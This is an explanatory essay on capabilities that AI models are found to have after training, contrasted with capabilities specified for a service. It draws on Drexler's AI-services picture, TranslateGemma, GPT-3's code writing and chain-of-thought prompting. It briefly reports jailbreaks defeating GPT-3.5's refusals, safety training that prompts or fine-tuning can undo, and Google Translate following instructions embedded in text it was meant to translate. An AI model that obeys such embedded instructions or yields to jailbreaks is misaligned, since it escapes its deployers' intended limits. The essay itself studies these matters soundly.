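# Capabilities discovered after training in general AI models and capabilities specified for a service

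## What is a specified capability, and what is a discovered one?

A specified capability of an AI system is an ability that its developer named in advance, built the system to have, and tested. A discovered capability is one that training did not aim at and that someone found afterwards. The distinction comes up mostly with general models (also called foundation models), such as the large language models behind chatbots, which developers train on broad data and people use for many tasks. It matters for researcher Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal to think of advanced AI as a collection of services, because Drexler expected people to know what each service could do. LessWrong, a discussion site on AI and rationality, defines a service in this sense as something that does a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time.

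*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of Google models with a stated job, translation, and gives test results from which a buyer can learn how well they do it, including where they do poorly. On a benchmark of 55 language pairs, the largest model averaged 3.09 on an automatic error score (lower is better), against 4.04 for the general model it was built from. Professional translators also marked errors in ten language pairs. They found the new model better in most, about level when translating into German, and worse from Japanese into English, where it mistranslated names.

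A general chatbot will probably do a decent job of translating the same sentence, and if the user then asks for a computer program, it will write that too. The user could not have known from the translation that the chatbot could write programs.

The two cases are close because TranslateGemma is Gemma 3, a general model, with further training. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), from Google DeepMind, credits Gemma 3 with vision, mathematics, chat and multilingual abilities. The translation team made 30% of one training mixture general instruction-following data so that the model would not lose its wider abilities. TranslateGemma therefore very likely has off-task capabilities, meaning abilities that its stated task does not need, partly by design.

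### From next-word prediction to a working service

A language model starts as a large mathematical function whose parameters, or weights, are random numbers. In pretraining, the developer has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. Nobody programs rules of grammar into it. An explainer by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the model's abilities as "discovered, not designed", since programmers specify how the network learns but not how it should produce a given answer, and they find out what a new model can do after it exists.

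That description fits pretraining better than later training, in which developers do aim for particular capabilities. The TranslateGemma team first trained Gemma 3 on texts paired with translations. They then used reinforcement learning, in which automatic judges scored the model's translations and training made high-scoring output more likely. Chatbot developers do much the same with human ratings of answers. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, describes the scientists' finding that progress increasingly comes from such refinement for specific tasks. A current general model has many specified capabilities, including programming.

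After training, the weights stay fixed, but the results people get from them vary a good deal. The prompt is the text the model receives. If it contains a few worked examples, the model can often learn the task from them with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Scaffolding is software around the model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes or call itself repeatedly. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a task by any of these means or by extra training.

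Regulators have begun to care about how hard testers try to elicit a model's capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the European Union's code of practice for general models, under which signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to what a potential misuser could manage and to the expected context of use. A half-hearted test will underestimate what the model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance observed in a test and the best that someone could obtain from the same model.

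### What it means to say that a model can do something

A model that answers 57 when a tester asks for 23 + 34 may still be unable to add. Harding and Sharadin give several reasons in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* A program that picks tokens at random will occasionally print 57. The prompt may have told the model to print 57 whatever the question, or the model may have memorised the answer. A wrong answer is also weak evidence that the model can't add, because rewording the question or telling the model to reason in steps often turns failure into success.

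The two philosophers propose, roughly, that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". More exactly, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions (a style of prompt, sampling settings, surrounding software) under which this conditional reliably holds across the test questions: if aiming at X is the best explanation of the model's output, then the output succeeds at X.

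Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for whether a model is "trying" to do X, and the word here makes no claim about a mind. The tester changes the input and checks that the output changes when something relevant to X changes and stays the same when something irrelevant does. If a model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model that is following an instruction to print 57 fails the test because it still prints 57 when the numbers change. The tester discards outputs that fail the check and scores the rest, treating the score with some suspicion if the remaining questions cover only a narrow range.

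This works well for sums, but Harding and Sharadin concede that it works less well for translation, because almost any change to the input is relevant. In such cases, they think researchers may have to look at the model's internal workings.

Other papers define capability differently. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires the average score over a distribution of questions and prompts to stay significantly above a baseline. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires the probability of a correct answer, within a fixed computing budget, to exceed a threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. An average over ordinary prompts could miss an ability that only one peculiar style of prompt brings out. Harding and Sharadin would count that ability, since their definition requires only one suitable set of conditions. Their definition seems better if the worry is what a determined user might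 extract, but it also makes inability hard to prove, because a tester would have to rule out an unlimited number of sets of conditions.

For practical purposes, a capability is what a system can reliably do under stated conditions, whether or not it normally does it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, propose that testers record these conditions, including the model's name and version, any fine-tuning, how they accessed it, the settings, the tools and the token or query budget.

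Conditions change most when a model goes into a product. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort capabilities by a system's "affordances", meaning the resources and openings for action available to it:

- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot saved in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat.
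- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system with no internet connection cannot browse the web, however good it would be at browsing.
- Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones and add whatever the system could do with affordances that it could obtain from where it stands. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers, but can browse, might find an online calculator.

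A deployed service includes the model and its instructions, tools, filters and permissions. Someone running a service is interested in its exposed capabilities, which are the abilities that users or inputs can reach through it as configured. These may be fewer than the model's own. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output of some kind. The model keeps its general ability, but the combination of model and filter lacks it. Philosophers say that the filter "masks" the ability. Real filters let some harmful outputs through. Configuration can also add abilities. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model that can't hack is given the documentation of hacking software in its standing instructions and acquires a dangerous skill by in-context learning. Testing the model alone can therefore overestimate or underestimate what the product can do.

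### What a system tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a system's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model from OpenAI, usually refused requests for offensive text. Sharkey and colleagues point out that it could still write such text, since users got it to do so with "jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's refusals.

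Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most abilities, much safety training makes a model try less often without changing how well it does when it tries. Their evidence is that such training changes the model relatively little, that a bit of further training easily undoes it, and that the right prompts get around it. Their definition has trouble with a model trained so thoroughly that it never attempts hate speech under any prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. A possible repair, which they borrow from earlier work on human abilities, adds that some action leading to X must be practically available to the model. For a language model, availability depends on how probable the action is.

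Measurement differs too. In the standard theory of test scores, the chance of success on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the ability of whoever takes the test, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the passage from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A tendency can do harm by being too strong or too weak, so Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, replace the single difficulty with a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂:

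P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the peak to 1. The researchers give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, though both may be able to do the arithmetic. In experiments on six families of language models, tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Tendencies and abilities together predicted it better than either did alone.

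The EU code also makes this distinction. According to CSET, it directs developers to consider propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, and affordances as well as capabilities. If a translation service handled a thousand ordinary requests without a single chatty reply, that would be good evidence of how it behaves on ordinary requests but weak evidence that it cannot chat.

### Four meanings of "unplanned"

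In *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, Xia and Zhu (2024) say that capability evaluation should cover a general system's planned, unplanned, emerging and dangerous capabilities. For narrow systems, they omit capability evaluation and have testers check only accuracy, quality and risk. TranslateGemma doesn't fit this scheme well because it is a narrow product made from a general model. "Unplanned" can also mean at least four things, which people often confuse.

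"Discovered" can mean that training did not aim at the ability. TranslateGemma can translate text inside pictures, though the team used no images in its translation training. On a set of 264 pictures, the largest model's error score fell from 2.03 to 1.58. The team tested for this ability and published the scores with the models. Gemma 3 could already handle images, so the result probably did not surprise the team.

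Calling a capability discovered can mean that nobody predicted it. CSET recounts that researchers in a 2021 forecasting competition badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022. The organisers had to name those tasks to ask about them, so the forecasters already knew which abilities were in question but misjudged how soon models would have them.

"Discovered" can also mean that nobody noticed the ability before release. Asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematics with no further training, and researchers found this kind of technique after training the models. Testers had already scored the models on mathematics, but those scores understated what the models could do.

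The last meaning is that nobody documented the capability. In February 2026, Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported that the app's Advanced mode sometimes followed instructions in the text it was supposed to translate, and chatted. Google had already announced that its general model Gemini was doing translation in the app, and Gemini was known to be able to chat, but chatting wasn't part of the app's stated purpose. Later that month Sheets (2026), a product manager at Google, announced an "ask" button for follow-up questions about a translation. This made some question answering an official feature, though the model could presumably answer questions already.

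In the strict sense, a discovered capability is an ability that training did not aim at and that someone found later. Chatting in Google Translate does not qualify, although it would look like a discovery to a company that bought the translation service and knew nothing about the model inside. The two cases also need different remedies, because a fuller manual can cover an undocumented ability but not one that the manual's author has never seen.

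### New abilities and new uses

People also find new uses for known abilities. A thread on Google's developer forum is about running the smallest TranslateGemma model inside Zotero, a program for managing research references. The model does what its makers built it to do, but they may never have thought of using it there. *‘Affordances’ for Machine Learning* (Davis, 2022) uses "affordances" more broadly than Sharkey and colleagues do, to mean the way a technology's features shape its uses without determining them.

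Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model can't create malware itself. More rigorous testing of the model will not reveal most new uses, because they depend on who the users are and what they want. The distinction is less clear when a new use brings new tools, since tools can extend what the system can do.

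A company that puts a translation model online knows the developer's scores for a list of language pairs, and it writes the instructions and chooses the filters and tools itself. But it usually did not train the model, and it cannot foresee everything users will enter.

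## Why did the AI-services picture expect a service's abilities to be known?

Drexler (2019) expected the neural networks inside AI services to stay opaque, but he thought people could still know roughly what a service was able to do. In his view, the way developers built a service would limit its information and abilities, and outsiders could reason about those limits. *Reframing Superintelligence*, his report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each developed for some task, including developing new services. Its main argument was against the common picture of very advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals.

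### The argument from cost

Drexler's main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers optimise a service for a bounded task.
2. Abilities that the task does not need use up resources, such as memory, training time and computing power.
3. Optimisation that counts these costs removes abilities that cost something and do not help with the task.
4. Abilities far from the task will therefore be absent.

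Drexler compares AI systems with vehicles. A race car can't carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record, though no engineer had to prevent either. In the same way, he says, an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, and theorem proving will be "reliably absent" from a vision system.

He makes the argument in words, but a formula helps to show what it depends on. Suppose a developer picks the system s with the highest value of

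V(s) − λC(s),

where V(s) is how well the system does its task, C(s) is the resources it uses, and λ is how heavily the developer counts those resources. An ability that adds nothing to V and something to C lowers the total, so the best system lacks it. Drexler points out that the weight on computing costs need not match real prices. A developer who wants a narrow system can choose the weight with that in mind.

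Drexler also makes an argument about information that does not depend on cost. If some information is missing from everything a system receives, in training and in use, it will be missing from the system's outputs too. A system can infer a little beyond what it receives, but none could work out a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that included no language. Rohin Shah (2019), in a LessWrong post also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, summarised the idea as looking at a service's inputs to infer what it could possibly know.

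In the discussion below the post, Shah, an AI safety researcher, said he found Drexler's view most compelling on the added assumption that a system becomes competent in a domain only through experience of that domain. If so, a list of what a system practised in training would come close to a list of its abilities. Donald Hobson, a commenter on the post, objected that people can often spot that a good plan of some new kind must exist, then find it and carry it out. He thought that a system that could not do this would not be very intelligent or useful. Much of the disagreement about discovered capabilities depends on which of them is right about a given kind of system.

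### What Drexler left open

Drexler calls the scope of a system's abilities "fuzzy, yet bounded", and does not promise a complete list of them. His examples of abilities a system would lack are all far from its task, so they give little guidance on closer ones, such as whether a translation system could also summarise. He also allows that a system trained to serve other systems might perform unknown tasks, though not ones that both use substantial resources and are irrelevant to what its users want. That leaves room for unknown abilities that use almost no resources, an exception that turned out to be very important.

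Drexler thought a narrow service could draw on broad knowledge. Good translation requires some understanding of sport, chemistry, history and human motives, and he expected developers to build in more and more of it. He thought the task would still stay bounded, because a translation system only turns one string of text into another. The training data, the objective and the limits on resources define the task implicitly, so nobody has to write a formal definition of translation.

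But a chatbot, like a translation system, turns one string of text into another. A request for a computer program is a string, and so is the program. This format rules out some actions, such as turning a steering wheel directly, but it doesn't limit the subject. If a translation system can only translate, its training must have made it so, and the argument again depends on the task that developers optimise for.

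### A general model has almost no off-task abilities

Pretraining is in one sense a tightly bounded task, since the model only predicts the next token, but the text it learns from is about nearly everything. Knowing how to add helps it predict the end of a worked sum, and knowing Greek helps it predict a page of Greek. In the formula, almost any ability that leaves traces in text adds to V. Cost-sensitive optimisation can therefore work as Drexler says and still produce a model with a huge range of abilities, since few of them are off-task until a company uses the model for a narrower job such as translation.

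A deployer who knew that a system met LessWrong's definition of a service would still know little about what the system could do. A chatbot's answer to a question is a bounded result produced with bounded time and resources, but those bounds do not limit the range of questions.

The argument from information holds up better for general models, though it is less useful. A general model can't report a private fact that is absent from its training text, prompts and tools unless it can infer it. But the training text covers so many subjects that few whole fields are missing, and a user can add more material in the prompt. Shah's assumption about experience has a similar problem, because a general model has had some experience, at least through reading, of most things that people write about.

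### Keeping an ability can be cheaper than removing it

Abilities that a task doesn't need take some resources, but training a new model for each task may take more. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services", Drexler's name for the whole collection), Matthew Barnett (2023) says that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, which he excuses because it came out two months before GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Barnett had understood the report to describe developers training a new model from scratch for each task with as little computation as possible, though Drexler may not have intended this. Barnett thinks this approach became very wasteful once training grew expensive.

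In Barnett's made-up example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. A general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. For a single task, the two approaches cost the same. For ten tasks, separate training would cost $10 trillion and the shared model about $1.01 trillion. A developer who wants to minimize costs will choose the shared model, and each of the ten services will start from a model with abilities it doesn't need.

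Drexler's own report includes an example of a network gaining abilities without needing more parameters. Google researchers had trained one translation model on 12 language pairs. It had 278 million parameters, no more than the model for a single pair, and performed reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Sentences with the same meaning had similar internal representations whatever the language, so the pairs could share much of the network. The result shows that a network's abilities need not take up separate space the way a vehicle's seats and engine do. It is weaker evidence about whether translation and theorem proving could share capacity, because the abilities in this model are all closely related.

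A developer may even need the extra abilities to get the wanted one. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small neural networks to determine whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. Each simple task used four positions, and a harder task combined four simple ones, for 16 positions in all. Of 40 networks trained on the simple and hard tasks together, 27 learned the hard task within two billion examples, while none of the 40 trained on the hard task alone did. A likely explanation is that the networks work out the answers to the four simple tasks first and then combine them.

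The researchers call this task contrived and do not know how strong the effect is elsewhere. They note that nobody has to train a self-driving car on a broad collection of text. But they also say that the most competent AI systems in any domain are now general ones, and that developers usually make a specialised model by training a general one further, which is called fine-tuning.

Drexler expected that developers could do something like train a system broadly and then remove the abilities it didn't need. He suggested that extracting a skill from a trained system could be easier than learning it from experience. He also listed distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, as a way to limit how much information a system holds.

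Michaud and colleagues tried another method, pruning, which deletes parts of a network. They trained networks on two groups of odd-or-even tasks and then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the hard task in one group. The skills were often entangled, so even after deleting as much as they could without permanently losing the wanted skill, the researchers could recover some of the unwanted one. In some networks, the unwanted skill did disappear.

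The results improved when they first trained the network further on the wanted task with a penalty on its weights. In place of the usual error L, this training minimised

L + λR,

where R adds up the overall size of the weights attached to each neuron. The penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero unless the task needs them. Afterwards, the researchers could prune harder, and the unwanted skill was robustly gone. This is very close to Drexler's proposal to charge for capacity, and it worked, at least in a tiny network where the researchers knew exactly which skill they wanted to keep.

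So the claim that optimisation removes costly abilities seems right when a developer deliberately optimises for narrowness. It is unreliable for other developers, some of whom, such as the TranslateGemma team, deliberately keep a model's wider abilities.

Companies still have some incentive to make models more specialised, as Drexler expected. Barnett expects them to compress models after fine-tuning, because a general model costs more to run than a specialised one. How much they compress a model should depend on its job, since a translation model might need far less computation than one that runs a company. But developers will stop compressing a model once it is cheap enough to run, even if it still has abilities its job doesn't require.

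The easiest way to give a general model a narrow job is to instruct it to do only that job, such as translation. The instruction changes the model's input and usually its behaviour, but it leaves the weights unchanged and so removes nothing from the model. The race car comparison does not fit this case, since a sign saying "passengers only" would not turn a race car into a bus.

### Could people test the parts separately?

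Cost was only one of Drexler's reasons. He also expected developers to build complex systems from reusable, separately testable components for jobs such as vision, motion planning and language. And he proposed giving a system access to outside resources during training, such as an efficient physics model. If the system can call that model, training puts little pressure on it to develop its own, and observers can tell when it uses physics by watching for the calls.

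This depends on systems having parts with distinct jobs. Shah doubted that systems would keep such parts. He thought deep learning had shown that training a whole system end to end, so that all of it adapts to the final result, eventually beats a structured design. He expected modular services to come first and more integrated systems to replace them as computing power and data grew. Drexler replied in an email, which Shah posted, that people habitually saw flexible optimisation as the problem, when it typically constrains a system's behaviour strongly.

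They disagreed less about specialisation, since even the integrated systems Shah had in mind would probably specialise in particular bounded tasks. Another commenter, jvmncs, came closer to what happened, imagining a single language model that served text classifiers, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translator, and improved with feedback from all of them. Shah replied that the main problem would be that the services' shared representation would become harder for people to interpret.

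Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, objected that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to ensure its safety, while weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo was writing about safety, but a similar trade-off seems to apply to knowing what services can do. A tester is more likely to find everything a small component can do, but then has to find out what the components can do together.

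Drexler accepted that some configurations of components could behave in unexpected and problematic ways, and thought developers would learn to avoid them. Peter McCluskey, also in the comments on Shah's post, thought the combination of a self-driving car, Google Translate, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover did not sound dangerous. He admitted he would like a more convincing reason than having looked for risks for a few minutes and found none.

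### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Suppose a developer does train a model from scratch for one narrow task, without using a general model. The usual evidence that it can do the task is its score on held-out data, meaning examples kept out of training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, show that such a score leaves a lot undetermined about how the model will behave.

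They treat a model as a function f that maps an input X to a label Y. Training looks for a function with a low expected error on data from the training distribution P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P,

where ℓ measures how wrong an answer is. Usually many functions do about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call the set of them F\*, and say that a training process is underspecified if it could return any of many members of F\*. It is like having the single equation x + y = 10 and wanting to know x. The held-out score supports a promise about average performance on more data from P, and every function in F\* keeps that promise. On other data they may differ widely.

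To check whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained models in the same way several times and changed only details that should not matter, such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's random starting weights. The resulting models had equivalent held-out scores. The researchers then gave them stress tests of several kinds:

- Some compared performance across groups within the data, such as people with different skin types.
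- Others changed the data as a whole, for instance by adding noise to images or using a different instrument to collect them.
- In contrastive tests, they altered a single input and checked whether the output changed when it shouldn't.

The models differed from one another on these tests in every application the team studied, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

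Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of training data that reward the wrong thing. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. Any model that did as well as possible on those data would have used the ink, so retraining on the same data would not have helped. With underspecification, F\* may contain a model that behaves well, but the training process has no way to select it over the others.

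Drexler's resource costs also would not distinguish two copies of a network that differ only in their starting weights. Both have the same size and take the same computation to run, so a developer who chooses by score and cost has no reason to prefer one. This makes his remark that training data and objectives define a task without any formal specification look more worrying, since the data and objectives may define the task too loosely to determine what the service does with unusual inputs.

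Still, this evidence concerns how well models do their own task when conditions change. It includes no case of a model with an unrelated ability, such as a medical imaging model that could translate Greek. Underspecification is a reason to doubt that a developer fully knows a specified capability, but it doesn't challenge Drexler's claim about very distant abilities. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour that an application requires, which should help with requirements someone has thought of.

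### Drexler's revision in 2023

In July 2023, Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He thought its abstract account of AI development fitted reality quite well, though language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but now a single general technology could translate, summarise, hold a conversation, answer medical questions and write code. Developers were fitting it to particular jobs with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts, and he concluded that general ability can support a focused role and even makes specialisation easier.

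In this reply, Drexler keeps much of his 2019 argument. He still holds that services have bounded roles and that a service with broad knowledge can have a narrow role, as he had said about translation. He still sees pressure towards smaller and more efficient models, and cites research in which small task-specific models outperformed much larger ones. He also still thinks that people can often infer the limits of an opaque system's knowledge and abilities, and says that current uses of language models are consistent with this.

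That last claim is hard to accept without qualification. If general ability supports the focused role, then we can no longer infer from the service's task which abilities the model lacks. Drexler does not explicitly give up this inference, but his reply is incompatible with it for a service that runs on a general model. He grants that fine-tuning and prompts keep such a model on its task only imperfectly. He also says that, depending on the prompt, the same model can pursue a bounded goal or propose a plan for world conquest.

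The remaining argument is mostly about propensities. A well-designed role can make a translation service translate nearly all the time, which may be all that most customers want. The original argument supported a stronger guarantee, because a strange prompt can't bring out an ability the service lacks.

Barnett adds that when developers build many services on a few general models, problems in a base model may carry over to everything made from it. Abilities that nobody has noticed presumably carry over too. But a tester who finds one in the base model learns where to look in all the services that use it.

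Drexler's 2019 inference still works where its assumptions hold. A developer who trains a small vision model from scratch on labelled photographs has good reason to expect that it can't prove theorems. If the developer instead builds the same photo service on a general model that also reads text, somebody would have to test whether that model can.

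## Which abilities of general models were found only after training?

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, could write simple computer programs, though its developers had done no special work to make it do so. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI then and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, said in the interview *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) that GPT-3's ability to write in the programming language Python had really surprised him. The team had scraped text from the web, and perhaps 0.1% to 1% of it was Python. Amodei granted that the programs were very simple and that GPT-3 could have memorised many of them, but said it could also write code for new situations that was not anywhere on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

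According to a press report of a talk by Amodei, quoted in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023), OpenAI discovered during training that GPT-3 could write Python and Italian, before outsiders could use the model. The company learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript.

The user was probably Sharif Shameem, the head of a start-up called Debuild. He tweeted about getting GPT-3 to write web page code on 13 July 2020, about two months after the model was announced (in May, according to the writer Gwern). In the tweet, reproduced by the news site AIhub, Shameem said he had needed to write only two examples to show GPT-3 what he wanted. He built a program around the model that turned descriptions into web pages. Business Insider describes him typing in a request for the Google logo, a search box and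 two light grey buttons. Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a newsletter round-up from the same summer, lists several other people who had got GPT-3 to write code, and adds that Shameem soon had it producing working apps.

The ability to write Python was unplanned in two of the four senses, because OpenAI had not aimed at it and at least one senior researcher had not predicted it. The ability to write web pages was also unplanned in a third sense, since OpenAI apparently did not notice it before release. That was only a modest surprise, because a company that knew its model could write Python might have guessed that it could write JavaScript.

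GPT-3's ability to write programs, discovered after training, was also weak. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), from OpenAI, introduced HumanEval, a test in which a model writes Python programs from short descriptions. GPT-3 solved 0% of the problems, while Codex, a GPT model further trained on code from GitHub, solved 28.8%. Programming had become a specified capability about fourteen months after GPT-3's announcement. The discovery mattered mainly because it showed OpenAI what to train for next.

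### Reasoning in steps

Step-by-step reasoning is the best-measured case. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models solved far more word problems when the prompt included examples with the working written out. Researchers already put solved examples in prompts, but these usually gave only the question and the answer. The team wrote out the intermediate steps for eight examples and called such a series of steps a chain of thought.

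One test problem was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. With ordinary examples in the prompt, the model answered 27. With worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which puts examples of problems solved step by step in the prompt, improved large models' results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A version of GPT-3 went from 15.6% correct to 46.9%, and the largest version of Google's PaLM went from 17.9% to 56.9%. The models' weights did not change. Small models did not benefit. They tended to write fluent steps that made no sense, and the smallest PaLM fell from 4.9% to 4.1%.

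Wei and colleagues also tested why the method worked, using an earlier Google model called LaMDA, which scored 6.5% with ordinary examples and 14.3% with worked ones. To check whether the steps helped only by giving the model more tokens, and so more computation, before it answered, they had it write a row of dots instead, and it scored 6.4%. They also had it give the steps after the answer, to check whether the worked examples merely helped it access relevant knowledge, and it scored 6.1%. The gain seems to have depended on the model writing out the actual steps before answering.

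On some tasks, a model's success depended a good deal on how the prompt was worded. When Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them could not write a prompt that worked, despite their best attempts, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Without that prompt, the team might reasonably have reported that the model couldn't reverse a list.

A model given worked examples in its prompt might be learning the method from them rather than using an ability it already had. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. To get a final answer, they fed the model's written reasoning back to it, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". The added sentence contains no mathematics, so any skill the model showed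 must already have been there.

The table shows how text-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, did on two sets of arithmetic problems with different prompts. The fourth row comes from *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), which describes a program that searches for better prompts. The program found a longer sentence beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way". The other rows are from Kojima and colleagues, whose GSM8K score with worked examples was slightly higher than Wei and colleagues' 46.9%.

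| What the tester added to the question | MultiArith (% correct) | GSM8K (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Only a cue to give the answer | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with answers but no steps | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| The sentence found by automated search | 82.0 | 43.0 |
| Eight examples with the steps written out | 93.0 | 48.7 |

A tester who had stopped at the first row of the table would have left an elicitation gap of at least 75 percentage points on MultiArith. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on the same problems, and not all of them helped. "Let's think" scored 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, which was lower than the score with no added phrase. The step-by-step sentence also didn't improve scores on common-sense questions.

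It did help the original GPT-3, which was two years old by then. Anyone with access could have typed the sentence at any time in those two years.

Step-by-step reasoning is the clearest case of an ability that nobody fully noticed before release, though people came close. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already trained models to write out intermediate steps. Kojima and colleagues mention that Reynolds and McDonell had tried a sentence similar to theirs in 2021 on a simple arithmetic problem, without measuring how well it worked across tasks. It is harder to say whether training had aimed at the ability. Kojima and colleagues concluded from OpenAI's publications that the company had not specially engineered these models for multi-step reasoning, but they had little information about the training data. Web text contains many worked solutions, so the models had very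 likely seen many of them.

### What a better prompt is worth

A rise of 30 points on one test is hard to compare with a rise of 10 on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such improvements into a common unit, the amount of extra training that would have had the same effect. They called it the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches some score, and that an enhancement such as a better prompt raises the score to p\*. Let C′ be the computation needed to train a model that reaches p\* without the enhancement. Then

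compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement did as much for that test as five times the training. Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five kinds:

- Tools, such as a calculator or a web browser.
- Prompting, including worked examples and step-by-step instructions.
- Scaffolding, such as a program that has a model set itself sub-tasks.
- Solution choice, in which the model produces many answers and some procedure picks one, for instance by majority vote.
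- Data, meaning better material for fine-tuning.

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked steps, is one example. Google trained PaLM models with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same amount of text, so training computation was roughly proportional to size and the larger model took about nine times as much (540/62). On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 29.9% with worked steps in the prompt, while the larger scored 17.9% without them. The prompting therefore improved results by more than a ninefold increase in training computation did. It required no extra training, but writing out the steps took up to ten times as much computation per answer.

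That figure is probably too high. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so extra computation looked less useful than it was. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models, they found smaller gains. They also warn that researchers tend to report the tests on which their own method does best, and that a large gain can mean only that extra training does little for that test.

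Most of the surveyed enhancements improved performance as much as using more than five times the training computation would have, and some as much as using more than twenty times. Those that needed fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The gains could be very uneven. Toolformer was a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. But it showed no significant improvement at translation, even with the translation system.

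Only part of this is evidence of hidden abilities. A prompt can bring out only what the model can already do or can pick up from the prompt itself, but fine-tuning can add abilities, and a web browser supplies information the model never had. In another of the surveyed cases, researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and it synthesised several chemicals. Davidson and colleagues think a compute-equivalent gain would be meaningless there, because a language model can't synthesise anything by itself. The measure helps a deployer estimate how much a system might improve after release, but it doesn't distinguish abilities that people found from abilities they added.

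### From prompting trick to training target

Developers soon began training models to reason step by step instead of relying on users to prompt for it. By late 2022, Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned a model on its own chains of thought and improved its scores on several reasoning tests, as Davidson and colleagues describe. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, to work through a problem before answering. These models write out their reasoning without being asked.

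Asking a model to think step by step helps much less than it used to. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested such prompts on models with and without built-in reasoning. Models without it improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Reasoning models gained very little and took 20% to 80% longer.

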